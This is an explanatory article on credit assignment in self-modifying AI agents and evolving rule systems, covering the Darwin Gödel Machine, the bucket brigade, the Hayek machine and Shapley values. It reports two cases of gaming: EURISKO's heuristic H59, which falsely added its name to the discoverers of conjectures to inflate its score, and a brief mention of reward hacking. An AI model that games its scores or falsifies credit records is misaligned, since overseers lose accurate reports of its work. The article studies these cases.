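# Credit assignment in evolving populations of self-modifying systems

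## What does credit assignment mean when programs rewrite themselves?

Credit assignment is the problem of deciding how much each part of a system contributed to a shared outcome. It arises when a learning system gets a single result for a long piece of work and has to work out what to change. The problem has recently taken an unusual form in AI programs that write their own successors. Researchers start with one program, let it produce altered copies of its own code, score the copies on test tasks, and use the ones they keep to produce further copies. After eighty rounds, the best program may score more than twice what the original did. Some of the changes along the way helped, some did nothing and some did harm, and a system that cannot tell them apart will copy them all alike.

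Minsky (1961), in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, stated the problem for a machine that plays chess or checkers. A vast number of internal decisions lead to a single win or loss, and Minsky asked, "How can we assign credit for the success among the multitude of decisions?" He granted that dividing the credit equally, so that each of a million decisions gets a millionth, works in certain machines whose parts are nearly independent, but such machines are correspondingly weak at solving problems. He preferred Allen Newell's idea of breaking the task into subgoals, so that the machine can learn from reaching a subgoal long before the game is over.

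Minsky's example of failure was a system built by R. M. Friedberg that generated random 64-instruction programs for a very simple simulated computer and ran them on tasks such as computing the AND of two bits. After each success, it raised the chance that the same instructions would appear again in the same positions. It learned to solve some extremely simple tasks, but took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky blamed this on giving credit to individual instructions. A single instruction does little by itself, so he argued that credit for a working program has to go to groups of instructions that do a job together, such as subroutines.

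### The loop, on one coding agent

A present-day coding agent is a language model together with the software that lets it read, write and run code. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey by Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), writes such an agent as a pair, A = (θ, Σ). θ is the model's weights, the numbers set by training. Σ is the scaffold around the model (many papers call it the harness), which the survey divides into prompts, memory, tools and control logic. New weights are slow and expensive to train, but the scaffold is ordinary software, so an agent that can edit software can edit its own scaffold.

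Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, let a coding agent do this for 80 rounds. The agent's language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed frozen throughout. The scaffold began with only two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and editing files. Each round adds one new agent, in four steps:

1. Propose. A reasoning model typically reads the log of a task that the parent agent failed and writes a proposal for improving the agent. The parent then implements the proposal in its own code, and the result is a child.
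2. Evaluate. The child attempts tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues with tests that check each fix. It gets 10 tasks at first, and 60 if it does well enough on those.
3. Select. The system discards children that do not compile or that have lost the ability to edit code. Among the rest, a higher score brings a higher chance of becoming a parent.
4. Retain. The survivors enter an archive, the stored set of all programs kept so far, and the next parent comes from there.

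The evaluator is whatever turns a program's behaviour into the score used for selection, in this case the benchmark's tests. Fitness, as in biology, means how many descendants a program gets, which here depends largely on its score. The best score in the population rose from 20% to 50%.

The system's name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will raise its expected future reward. Such a proof would settle the question of credit in advance. Zhang and colleagues consider these proofs impossible in practice and rely on tests instead, so any judgement about credit must be based on the test scores.

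### Which programs modify themselves

Plenty of systems run a loop like this one without modifying themselves. The difference lies in where the improvement procedure sits, that is, the part of the system that proposes and writes modifications. Ren and colleagues write the self-modifying case as

Σ(t+1) = I<sub>Σ(t)</sub>(Σ(t); S(t)),

where S is the signal from running and testing the agent, and I is the improver. The subscript on I is the important part: the improver belongs to the current scaffold, so a change to the scaffold can change the improver too. With a fixed optimizer outside the agent the subscript disappears, and the fiftieth generation gets its edits from the same editor as the first.

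An ordinary genetic algorithm is of this fixed kind. It has a population, a fitness score and lines of descent, but a programmer wrote the rules for mutating and recombining candidates, and no candidate can change them. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's coding agent for open scientific problems, replaces random mutation with a language model. The model's edits are far better informed than random ones, but the model itself is fixed, and a better candidate algorithm does not make its next edit any better. Ren and colleagues list AlphaEvolve with the Darwin Gödel Machine under "full scaffolding" improvement, though by their own formula it fits there poorly. ADAS (Automated Design of Agentic Systems) is closer to self-modification because its evolving programs are themselves agents, but Zhang and colleagues point out that a fixed meta-agent writes all of them. The Darwin Gödel Machine also becomes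 a system of this fixed kind if the initial agent edits every descendant, and its designers ran that version as a comparison.

Self-modifying programs are older than language models. EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat built in the early 1980s, stored its problem-solving heuristics as data that it could alter and test. Ren and colleagues, citing a 1987 criticism by Schmidhuber, note that its success depended heavily on the user, who interpreted the output and pruned unproductive heuristics by hand. The user was therefore doing much of the credit assignment. The recent coding agents use a benchmark for this instead. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) describes one that edits its own codebase and improved from 17% to 53% on a random subset of SWE-bench Verified.

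Most of these systems change only the scaffold. Zhang and colleagues envisage agents that rewrite their own training scripts, and left this out because of the computing it would take. *SIA* (2026) is an exception: it changes the scaffold until that process converges and then updates the model's weights. (There is also a large literature on models that train on data they have generated. The survey counts this as self-improvement, reasonably enough, but typically an external training algorithm makes the actual change.)

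Weight updates make credit harder to assign. A bad prompt is easy to remove, but a regression absorbed into the weights is, as Ren and colleagues put it, notoriously difficult to trace. If weights and scaffold change in the same loop, the system also has to decide after each failure whether to reword a prompt, rewrite a tool or adjust the weights. The survey lists this as an open problem.

Every self-modifying system has some parts that its programs cannot change. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent cannot change the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive, and a separate reasoning model proposes the changes that the agent carries out.

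### What can receive the credit

*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (Rong He, 2026) reanalyses the public logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine. It describes a proposal from early in one run to let the editing tool change a range of lines instead of having to rewrite the whole file. If an agent with this tool scores well, one might conclude that the tool is useful to the agent, that adding it was an improvement at the time, or that the agent which first had it is a good parent for new agents. The first claim is about a component, the second about a modification and the third about an ancestor, and any of them can be true while the others are false.

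A component is a part of a program that can change separately, such as a rule, a tool, a prompt or a module. Components are hard to credit because they interact. Suppose an agent solves 20 tasks out of 100. It still solves 20 if we add only a tool for running tests or only an instruction to check its work, but it solves 30 if we add both. Removing either one then reduces the total by 10, so crediting each component with the drop caused by its removal assigns 20 tasks of credit for a gain of 10. Crediting each component with the gain when it was added gives all the credit to the one added second.

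The credit a change receives also depends on the evaluator. In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, much of the early gain came from features that made file editing faster and the agent cheaper to run, and the agent had a limit of five minutes per problem. Those features would presumably have received less credit under a longer time limit.

A modification is a change at one point in a lineage, the line of ancestors that leads to one program. The natural measure of its worth is the child's score minus the parent's:

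Δ = (tasks repaired − tasks broken) / N,

where N is the number of tasks both attempted. In the logs that He examined, a typical edit repaired about 7 tasks and broke about 6, out of 58. The net effect is one task, or under two percentage points, and it is the small remainder of two much larger numbers. Over the 39 measured edits in the main SWE-bench run the average change was +1.1 points, with a standard deviation of 7.2.

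Part of that spread is noise, because a language model can behave differently on each attempt and the system evaluated each agent only once. He estimates the noise at about 3.3 points from a run in which every working child replaced its parent regardless of score, assuming that the edits in that run had no real effect. A child that scores three points higher than its parent may therefore be no better.

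One might hope that the rise from 20% to 50% shows that the modifications were good ones on the whole. It does not. He simulated the run with edits whose true effects varied but averaged zero, so that the editor did as much harm as good, and let selection work on them. The best score in the simulated runs had a median of 51%. Some edits in such a population are real improvements and deserve credit, but the editor had no general tendency to produce them, and the rise comes from the sorting. (The simulation took its settings from the same runs it was meant to reproduce. It shows that selection over such edits would be enough, without ruling out other explanations.)

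Designers can make credit assignment easier by limiting how much each child changes. The system in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) starts each exploratory child from the same parent and instructs the agent to make exactly one change, with no adjacent features and no alterations to the tests. If two siblings then behave differently, there are only two changes to consider. This does not help with noise or with modifications whose benefits come late. An edit that makes an agent save notes on its work is useless until some descendant gains the code to read them. Zhang and colleagues therefore keep low-scoring agents in the archive as stepping stones that may lead to improvements much later. An edit can also earn immediate but undeserved credit by raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure, which researchers call reward hacking.

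An ancestor can deserve credit for its descendants, whatever its own score. The relevant unit is the clade, a program together with all its descendants. A program might have good descendants because its code is easy to build on, or because it is good at making modifications. Zhang and colleagues assume that programs with higher benchmark scores are also better at making modifications, since editing one's own code is a coding task. *SelfSearch* (2026) uses the same overlap in the other direction. Its agent improves by studying records of its own self-modification, without task scores, on the hypothesis that reading unfamiliar code, diagnosing failures and checking changes are useful for both self-modification and other tasks. Because a single agent does both, one edit can affect both abilities, and not necessarily in the same direction.

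The logs give the assumption only limited support. Better agents did not appear to make better edits, since the gain from an edit did not grow with the parent's score. The estimated slope was slightly negative (−0.15, with a confidence interval from −0.35 to +0.02). However, agents that edited themselves produced working children more often than the fixed initial agent did when it edited its descendants. A good ancestor may therefore be one that produces more working children, rather than one whose working children improve more on average.

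Measuring this capacity directly takes a lot of computation, because the only direct evidence is an agent's descendants, and each one has to be built and tested. Eighty rounds produce eighty children, divided among all the possible parents. The improvement procedure may also change between generations. If an agent in the fifth generation gains a better way of carrying out edits, its descendants edit with a different procedure than its ancestors did. A good result in the twentieth generation could then be due to the edit made there, to the change fifteen generations earlier that made the edit possible, or to luck on the 60 tasks used for testing.

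## How can reward be passed back through a chain of components?

A program made of many small rules may get a reward only after a long sequence of them has run, and the early rules may have mattered most. John Holland, best known for his work on genetic algorithms, spent much of the 1970s and 1980s on programs he called classifier systems, in which this problem arises constantly.

A classifier system is a population of condition-action rules, such as "if the situation looks like this, do that". The condition is typically a string of 1s, 0s and # signs, where # matches either value, so 1#0 matches both 110 and 100. Several rules may match at once and compete to fire. Each rule has a number called its strength, the system's running estimate of how useful the rule is. Strength helps determine which rule fires. It also determines which rules become parents when a genetic algorithm recombines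 existing rules into new ones, and which weak rules the new ones replace. If the strengths are wrong, the system therefore acts badly and also breeds new rules from the wrong parents.

### The bucket brigade

Holland (1985), in *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm*, treats each rule as a middleman who buys from the rule before and sells to the rule after. The payments are only additions and subtractions of strength. In the simplest case, with one rule firing at a time, they work like this:

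1. Bid. Every matching rule bids a fraction of its strength. (In Holland's full version, rules with more specific conditions bid a larger fraction.)
2. Pay. The highest bidder fires, and the system subtracts the bid from its strength.
3. Pass back. The system adds that amount to the strength of the rule that fired just before and set up the situation.
4. Reward. When the environment pays out, the rule that is firing at that moment receives the reward.

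Suppose a robot has to fetch a parcel from behind a closed door by using three rules in order: OPEN the door, ENTER the room and GRAB the parcel. Each rule starts with a strength of 100 and bids 10 per cent of it, and grabbing the parcel brings a reward of 60.

On the first pass, OPEN gives up 10, which leaves the system because no rule fired before it. ENTER passes 10 to OPEN, and GRAB passes 10 to ENTER, so OPEN and ENTER are both back at 100. GRAB has 90 left, receives the reward and ends at 150. On the second pass, GRAB bids 15 instead of 10, so ENTER gains 5. On the third pass, ENTER has more than 100 to bid from for the first time, and OPEN makes its first gain, of half a point.

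| Passes completed | OPEN | ENTER | GRAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 150 |
| 2 | 100 | 105 | 195 |
| 3 | 100.5 | 114 | 235.5 |
| 10 | 135 | 232 | 426 |
| 50 | 544 | 583 | 597 |

The strengths settle at 600, the reward divided by the bid fraction. At that point GRAB receives 60 from the environment and passes 60 to ENTER, which passes 60 to OPEN. In *Credit Assignment in Rule Discovery Systems Based on Genetic Algorithms*, Grefenstette (1988) proved that the rules in a chain of any length end up with equal strengths, so the last rule gets no lasting advantage from being close to the reward.

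However, rules with equal strength may not contribute equally. If a fourth rule made the robot wave between opening the door and entering the room, and it kept winning its turn, its strength would also settle at 600. The bucket brigade credits every rule in a sequence that leads to reward. Testing whether the wave was necessary requires comparing runs with and without it, which is the idea behind Shapley values.

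The algorithm needs no record of which rules fired, since reward passes only between neighbouring rules. But it is slow. Holland estimated that a reward takes about *n* repetitions to reach a rule *n* steps back. To speed this up, he proposed a "bridging" rule that stays active for the whole of a plan, such as going home. Because it is active both at the start and when the reward arrives, it can pass reward to the rule that launched the plan the next time the plan runs. Holland expected genetic search to build plans around such rules, but Grefenstette reports that on chains of around eight steps, classifier systems had trouble assigning credit unless researchers designed the bridging rules specially.

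### Paying every rule at the end

Profit sharing, an older scheme from Holland and Judith Reitman, waits until the reward arrives and then pays every rule that took part. In Grefenstette's version, each of these rules gives up one bid and receives the same fraction of the reward:

S ← S − bS + bR,

where S is the rule's strength, b the bid fraction and R the reward. With b = 0.1 and a reward of 500, a rule at 100 moves to 140, a tenth of the way towards 500. The first rule in a chain learns as fast as the last. (Grefenstette also scales the reward by b in his bucket brigade, so strengths there settle at the reward itself. The three rules above would settle at 60.)

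The drawback is that the system has to remember which rules fired and know where one episode ends and the next begins. In chess the sensible episode is a whole game. If the program also got a small reward for capturing a piece, and that reward ended the episode, a rule that fired only before the capture would get no share of the reward for a later checkmate.

Grefenstette compared the two schemes on a small problem that can be pictured as an Othello endgame. One starting position leads to a position where a rule called R6 wins 1000 points. From the other, the program can choose rule R5, which leads to a narrow win worth 300 points, or rule R4, which leads to a position where R6 also fires but loses and earns nothing. He switched the genetic algorithm off and ran 1000 episodes with each scheme.

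Under profit sharing, R4's strength fell to 4 while R5's was 300, so the program learned to take the narrow win. Under the bucket brigade, R4's strength rose to 644, more than twice R5's, because R4 received strength from R6, which was strong from wins elsewhere. The program kept choosing R4 and losing. It averaged 526 points out of a possible 650, compared with 628 under profit sharing.

Profit sharing is clearly the better guide to action here, but the bucket brigade's strengths contain information that profit sharing misses. Rules that often fire in sequence drift towards the same strength, so similar strengths suggest that the rules work together.

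### Single rules or whole rule sets

Both schemes credit single rules, whereas Stephen Smith's LS-1, developed at the University of Pittsburgh around 1980, credits whole rule sets. Each member of its population is a complete program, written as a list of rules. The system runs each program on several tasks, gives it one score, and gives higher-scoring programs more offspring. Crossover then cuts two parent lists and swaps the pieces.

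LS-1 never calculates the value of a single rule, but groups of rules still get some credit, because a group that tends to appear in high-scoring programs is copied more often. This works only if the group survives crossover, which usually separates rules at opposite ends of a list. Smith tried reversing random stretches of the list to bring related rules together, but this helped only slightly.

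Grefenstette's system, RUDI, uses each kind of credit for the task it suits best. It selects rule sets for reproduction by their overall score and chooses which rule to fire by profit-sharing strength. Just before crossover, it sorts the rules in each set by bucket-brigade strength. This places rules that fire in sequence next to each other, so an offspring is likely to inherit them together.

He tested it on a grid of 288 states, 9 rows by 32 columns. The program starts in the top row and takes eight steps down, going left, straight or right each time, and a reward between 0 and 1000 comes only at the bottom. From some starting points the best reward is far enough away that seven of the eight steps must go in the same direction, so early mistakes are costly. Each system in the LS-1 style had 50 sets of 64 rules and ran for 50 generations. The averages over five runs were:

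| System | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Best possible | 1000 |
| RUDI | 943 |
| LS-1 with profit sharing, without sorting | 791 |
| LS-1 with a random choice among matching rules | 724 |
| Classifier system with profit sharing | 632 |
| Classifier system with the bucket brigade | 468 |
| Random moves | 250 |

The top three systems are the easiest to compare because they used the same population size and number of generations. Profit sharing added 67 points to plain LS-1, and sorting by bucket-brigade strength added another 152. The gap between RUDI and the two classifier systems is harder to interpret because they differ in more than how they assign credit. Grefenstette found similar results on six other grids but called for more tests to determine the method's limits. All of these problems were artificial and designed so that long chains of decisions matter.

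### Predicting the reward

Grefenstette also noticed that the bucket brigade is closely related to temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton analysed in 1988 and which has since become a basic method of reinforcement learning. If rule *j* fires straight after rule *i*, the bucket brigade changes the strength of *i* by

S<sub>i</sub> ← S<sub>i</sub> + b(S<sub>j</sub> − S<sub>i</sub>).

The simplest temporal-difference method changes the estimated value V of a state s, after a step to the state s′, by

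V(s) ← V(s) + α(r + γV(s′) − V(s)),

where α is the size of the adjustment, r is any reward received on that step, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Without a discount or an immediate reward, the two formulas are the same. Each moves an estimate towards the next estimate in the sequence instead of waiting for the final result.

The methods differ in whether they store an estimate for each state or, like the bucket brigade, for each rule. Grefenstette considered the bucket brigade's approach an advantage because there are usually far fewer rules than states. In his Othello example, however, rule R6 fires in both a winning and a losing position, so its single estimate cannot distinguish between them.

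Stewart Wilson's XCS (1995) dealt with this by replacing the single strength value with two measures. Each rule has a prediction of its payoff, which the system uses to choose actions, and a measure of how accurate that prediction has been, which determines whether the rule reproduces. R6 would do badly in XCS because its payoff is sometimes 1000 and sometimes nothing, so its prediction is wrong nearly every time. Two narrower rules, one for each position, would both be accurate and survive. The one that predicts a loss is worth having because the system can use it to avoid that action.

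Holland had welcomed general rules that are often wrong, as long as more specific rules outbid them where they fail, but XCS tends to remove such rules from the population. XCS also chooses parents only from rules that proposed the same action in the same situation, so a rule that reliably earns a reward of 300 where no more is available does not have to compete with rules that earn 1000 elsewhere.

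XCS passes reward back using an adapted form of Q-learning, a temporal-difference method that uses the best prediction available at the next step. Bull's *On using ZCS in a Simulated Continuous Double-Auction Market* describes the scheme in ZCS, Wilson's earlier and simpler system, as very similar to Q-learning. XCS became the most studied classifier system, and credit assignment in the field has been much closer to mainstream reinforcement learning ever since.

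### An economy with property rights

Eric Baum instead thought that classifier systems had difficulties because Holland's economy had bad rules. He introduced an alternative, the Hayek machine, named after the economist, in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (1996). The details here come from the later version that Baum and Durdanovic developed in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (2000).

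The population consists of small programs, called agents, each with an amount of money. The system repeatedly auctions the right to act on the world. Each agent simulates its own program on the current state and returns a number, in effect an estimate of what the resulting state is worth. It bids that number, or all its money if it has less. The highest bidder pays the previous winner, carries out its actions, and collects any reward plus the winning bid in the next auction. For example, an agent that buys a half-built stack of blocks for 40, adds two blocks, and sells it for 42 makes a profit of 2.

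Agents that become rich enough create mutated copies of themselves, give them starting capital and take a share of their profits, typically a tenth. The system removes any agent whose money falls below its initial capital. Each agent also pays a tiny tax on the instructions it runs.

The system relies on two principles. First, trades conserve money, so one agent receives whatever another pays. Second, everything has an owner whose rights the system enforces. One agent at a time owns the whole world, and only that agent can act on it, collect its reward or sell it. The owner can refuse to sell by outbidding the others, which costs nothing because the owner would be paying itself.

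Baum and Durdanovic argue that under these conditions, if agents make only profitable trades, a newcomer can earn money only by increasing what the world pays the system. Agents that make bad trades go broke. Selection on individual profit then favours the same agents as selection on the system's performance. The argument describes where the economy should end up, but does not guarantee that mutation will find the agents the economy needs.

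They tested Hayek on a block-stacking task with four stacks. The first stack is a template. Hayek has to copy its sequence of colours onto the second stack by moving one block at a time between the second, third and fourth, then declare that it is done. A correct copy earns a reward equal to the height of the stack, and anything else earns nothing. They started training with small stacks and raised the height as Hayek improved.

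In the best run, the system solved almost 90% of problems with 200 blocks in the template, and hundreds of agents acted in sequence before a single reward. The agents divided the work. A few removed wrong blocks from the second stack, about a thousand tried different ways of adding correct ones, and others signaled that the task was finished. A neural network trained by temporal differences managed eight blocks on an easier version of the task, in which it did not have to signal that it was finished.

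Both of those results relied on a hand-written function that counts how many blocks are already correct. Without it, Hayek reached about 50 blocks and the network reached four. The researchers had therefore supplied much of what makes a state easy to value, although Hayek did far better than the network with or without the function. Hayek did less well on Rubik's cube, where it learned to solve about half the cube and then stopped improving.

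Baum and Durdanovic also deliberately broke their own rules. When they let trades between agents create money, the population learned to exploit the source of money instead of solving the problems. When money leaked out too fast, the economy collapsed into essentially random agents. They violated property rights by choosing each auction's winner at random, with a probability proportional to its bid, as ZCS does, so an owner could no longer keep the world by bidding the most. These runs never solved problems with more than six blocks, even with the counting function. The drop from 200 blocks to six is the best evidence that the payment rules matter, since everything else was the same.

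In the market, agents must on average sell for more than they paid, so bids must rise along a stable chain. A good program whose steps happen to bid in the wrong order would therefore go bankrupt before it could prove useful.

In another experiment, some agents only wrote or modified other agents. They received a tenth of the profits of the agents they created, a tenth of what those agents earned from their own creations, and so on. When an agent modified existing code, it split the payment with whoever held the rights to that code. (Schmidhuber's success-story algorithm, by contrast, judges a modification by the rate of reward since it was made.) After a week of computation, this system performed 30% to 50% better than a control that replaced each creation with a random mutation, so the creators had apparently learned something about making good agents. But the extra machinery slowed the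 system so much that it did no better than the plain version of Hayek.

### Credit without contribution

Holland had considered one kind of rule that collects payments it has not earned. Such a "parasite" sends a message that can trigger GRAB, but does nothing to get the robot into the room. GRAB also requires the parcel to be in view, so it often does not fire, and the parasite then receives nothing in return for the bid it paid. After enough losses, the parasite is too weak to compete.

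That works if rules fire one at a time. But Holland designed his systems for many rules to fire in parallel, and they divide the reward equally among all rules active at the time. Suppose four useful rules earn 60 between them, or 15 each. If a fifth rule is active but contributes nothing, all five get 12. Even if the fifth rule interferes and reduces the total reward to 50, it still receives 10, and it gains as long as its bid is less than 10. Baum and Durdanovic call this a tragedy of the commons, and it is their main reason for letting only one agent own the world at a time. Holland mentions a parasite that fires alongside a useful rule, but does not analyse it.

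Temporal-difference methods also have free riders. Westerdale's *Learning Resembles Evolution even when using Temporal Difference* (2024) shows that in a broad class of learning systems, action sequences become more or less frequent by the same formula as strings of genes in an evolving population. The basic result assumes a correct value for every state. Real systems have far too many states for that, so they must group states together, which distorts the values. Westerdale identifies "freeloaders" as a major source of this distortion.

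The most direct way to get undeserved credit is to change the record of who did what. Lenat's EURISKO kept a score called Worth for each of its heuristics, on a scale up to 1000. Lenat, in *EURISKO*, recalls that one of the first heuristics the program invented, H59, quickly reached 999. He was excited, and at first could not see what made it so good. After watching it closely he found that whenever the program made a valuable new conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. (Later retellings sometimes say that it claimed credit for other heuristics, but Lenat's account speaks of conjectures.)

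A free-riding rule in a classifier system exploits how the system divides the reward. H59 altered the information EURISKO used to assign credit, so a better formula would not have helped. The Hayek machine avoids this problem partly because its agents are so limited. In the block-stacking task they can look at blocks, move them, calculate and declare that they are done, but they have no instruction for changing a bank balance or the auction itself. EURISKO's heuristics had full access to the program's code, including any safeguard Lenat might add. He found this kind of cheating particularly hard to prevent, and eventually set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify, an early example of a protected boundary.

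## How can one component's contribution be isolated by comparison?

We can find out whether the robot needed to wave on its way to the parcel by running it again without the wave. If it still fetches the parcel, we give the wave no credit.

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer built a reward on this comparison in the late 1990s. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* they called it the "wonderful life utility", after the film in which an angel shows a man what his town would be like if he had never been born. The usual name is now the difference reward:

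D<sub>i</sub> = G(z) − G(z<sub>−i</sub>),

where G is the score of the whole system, z is the system with all its components, and z<sub>−i</sub> is the same system without component *i*.

The second term does not depend on anything component *i* does, so a change to *i* raises D<sub>i</sub> only if it raises G. A component therefore cannot benefit while harming the system, the way free-riding rules can. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* calls a system with this property "factored". The guarantee covers only changes to one component at a time.

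Giving every component the full score G would also align the components with the system, but each one would then get credit for the others' work. Agogino, Tumer and Miikkulainen (2005), in *Efficient Credit Assignment through Evaluation Function Decomposition*, make this objection to genetic algorithms that give a whole chromosome one score. Their method gives each gene its own evaluation function, and it learned to balance two poles on a cart in 20% fewer trials than the best existing genetic algorithms.

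### Dividing a shared gain

Suppose a coding agent can have two tools, A and B:

| Tools | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Neither | 20% |
| A alone | 30% |
| B alone | 20% |
| Both | 50% |

The difference reward is 50 − 20 = 30 points for A and 50 − 30 = 20 points for B. These rewards add up to 50 points, although the total gain is only 30, because the 20 points that appear only when both tools are present are counted once for each tool.

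The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a coalition, avoids this double counting. It adds the components one at a time, notes how much each one raises the score when it arrives, and averages over every possible order:

φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S ⊆ N∖{i}</sub> [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

Here N is the set of all *n* components, S is any group that does not contain *i*, and v is a group's score. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before *i*.

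Tool A adds 10 points if it is added first and 30 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 20. Tool B adds nothing if it is added first and 20 if it is added second, so its value is 10. The two values add up to the total gain of 30. The Shapley value splits equally the 20 points gained only when both tools are present. This equal split is a convention, since the scores don't show which tool should get more of the credit.

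The difference reward is better for deciding whether to delete B from the finished agent, because it measures the 20 points the agent would lose. The Shapley value is better for explaining where the whole gain came from.

Exact Shapley values also require far more computation than difference rewards. Difference rewards for *n* components require *n* + 1 versions of the program, the complete one and one with each component missing. Exact Shapley values require all 2<sup>n</sup> combinations. For ten components that is 11 versions against 1,024, and for twenty it is 21 against more than a million. Each version has to attempt the whole set of test tasks, and the measurements have to be repeated as the population's programs change.

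Researchers therefore often estimate Shapley values from a sample of the possible orders. *SkillShapley* (2026) does this for the steps of written instructions that an agent follows. It also checked the exact Shapley values by deleting the highest-ranked steps first. Performance fell faster with the Shapley ranking than with any other ranking tested, including those from difference rewards.

The difference reward needs less computation and may still be good enough. *Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two measures on teams of language-model agents, calling the difference reward "leave-one-out". Their average rank correlation ranged from 0.66 to 0.82, depending on the kind of change, and leave-one-out used 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens. But on a team in which two agents had the same role, the correlation fell to between 0.10 and 0.50. Removing either agent made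 little difference because the other could still do the work, and leave-one-out gave most of the team almost no credit.

### What to put in the component's place

"Without the component" can mean several things. One can delete an agent from a team, give it a different language model or improve its prompt. Lu and colleagues found that these comparisons favour different agents. Deleting a coordinator may stop the whole team from working, which would give the coordinator a lot of credit even if its decisions are mediocre.

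This matters when credit guides the next change. Teams averaged 44.2% success when the researchers used deletion to choose which agent's prompt to improve, and 48.0% when they chose by measuring the effect of improving each agent's prompt.

Using a language model to predict the effect of removing a component can save money, but on a planning benchmark set in Minecraft, the predictions disagreed with the real result in 30% to 52% of cases. Most errors were predictions that the reduced team would succeed when it actually failed, and more capable models were not consistently more accurate.

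### Scoring a component in several teams

Evolution can also do some of the comparing by testing each component with different partners. In cooperative coevolution, which Mitchell Potter and Kenneth De Jong developed, each kind of component has its own population. To score a component, the system combines it with partners from the other populations and tests the resulting team.

Khare, Yao and Sendhoff (2004), in *Credit Assignment Among Neurons in Co-evolving Populations*, studied a system with one population of neurons and another of networks built from them. A neuron may belong to several networks, so the system must determine how much credit the neuron deserves within each network and how to combine those credits into a single fitness value.

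A component's measured contribution depends on which other components are present. In the example above, B adds 20 points to a team that has A and nothing to a team that doesn't. B's average contribution is therefore 10 points when half the teams have A and 18 when nine in ten do, even though B's own code hasn't changed. If B appears before A, it adds nothing and may die out before A exists.

Judging each component by its best team's result instead of its average result would protect B once A exists somewhere, but it would also reward mediocre components that happened to be in one excellent team.

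### Useless changes that spread

Self-modifying agents usually do not have separate populations of components. A child starts as a copy of its parent's entire program, so when one change is useful, every other change in that program is copied along with it, which biologists call hitchhiking. Counting how many descendants carry a change therefore overrates changes that were merely copied alongside a useful one.

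In *Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures* (2026), two automated design methods, KDLoop and AFlow, each evolved an agent that follows directions through a building. The researchers then added each surviving edit by itself to the original agent, which had a success rate of 39.4%.

KDLoop and AFlow had both found an edit that handles small differences in elevation better. When this edit alone was applied to the original agent, KDLoop's version added 5.7 points and AFlow's added 5.2. The complete evolved agents gained 5.6 and 6.6 points, respectively. Each of the other edits changed the result by between −3.6 and +0.3 points. Neither method's credit assignment had distinguished the useful edit from the ones selected alongside it.

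Testing edits one at a time can also underrate them. Adding tags to the agent's history lowered the score by 3.6 points when tested alone, but it was one of the edits in the AFlow agent that gained 6.6 points overall. The edit may be harmless or even helpful when combined with the others, although differences of a few points could also be noise.

Most evolved agents never get even this test. *DarwinX* (2026) describes an agent whose score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, rose from 75.5% to 83.2% after it gained seven new skills, all for checking its work before finishing. Its developers acknowledge that the skills were selected together, so the result does not show how many of them matter.

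### The Mendel Gödel Machine

All these comparisons judge components after they have been written, but a program about to edit itself first needs to know which part of it caused a failure. The Darwin Gödel Machine typically bases this diagnosis on the log of a single failed task, and the failure may have had causes specific to that task. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the agent a second log to compare with the first.

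The system has an archive of coding agents and chooses parents by the results of their whole clade, a method it takes from Wang, Piękos and colleagues' *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025). It then makes one of three kinds of modification:

- Clonal mutation uses one failure. The agent reads the log and edits its own code to avoid similar failures.
- Reaction-norm mutation uses the same agent's logs from two tasks, at least one of which it failed. The agent looks for a weakness that appears in both. (A reaction norm, in biology, is the way one genotype turns out in different environments.)
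- Cross-lineage hybridization uses logs from two agents of different lineages that attempted the same task. If one of them succeeded, the other studies what it did and adapts the useful behaviour to its own code. If both failed, the agent with the better record makes the edit.

When all three are possible, the system picks clonal mutation 10% of the time and each of the other two 45% of the time. The logs are already in the archive, so the comparisons require no extra test runs.

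Hybridization uses one agent as an example for modifying another, but does not copy code between them as crossover does in a genetic algorithm. In one case, two agents in separate lineages failed a JavaScript exercise about chess queens. A descendant of one solved it after learning to treat the tests as an exact specification of names, values and error messages. A later agent in that lineage then served as the example for an agent in the other lineage, and the resulting child also solved the exercise.

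#### Why a second log should help

Suppose a task depends on five components of the agent: the file search, the editor, the test runner, the error parser and the planner. Only the editor has a bug. A single failure doesn't show which component caused it, so an agent that picks one at random to repair has a one in five chance of picking the editor.

The same agent then fails a second task, which depends on the editor, the test runner and three components that the first task did not use. If the same fault caused both failures, it must lie in the editor or the test runner, and the chance of guessing the right one rises to one in two.

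Liu and colleagues write the chance that an edit repairs a fault as

p = s × (faulty suspects / all suspects),

where s is the chance that the repair works once the agent has picked a faulty component. With s = 0.8, the second log raises p from 0.16 to 0.40.

More generally, suppose each task uses *k* of the agent's *L* components, and two failures share a single fault. The expected number of suspects falls from *k* to

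1 + (k − 1)² / (L − 1),

if the other components are independent random draws. With the values in the researchers' simulation, *L* = 100 and *k* = 5, that is about 1.2.

Hybridization instead narrows the list of possible causes by comparing the failed agent with one that passed the same task. Components that work the same way in both agents are unlikely to explain the failure. Ruling out even one component that didn't cause the failure is enough to raise p. The paper's Proposition 1 is that both kinds of comparison therefore give a strictly higher chance of a successful repair than clonal mutation.

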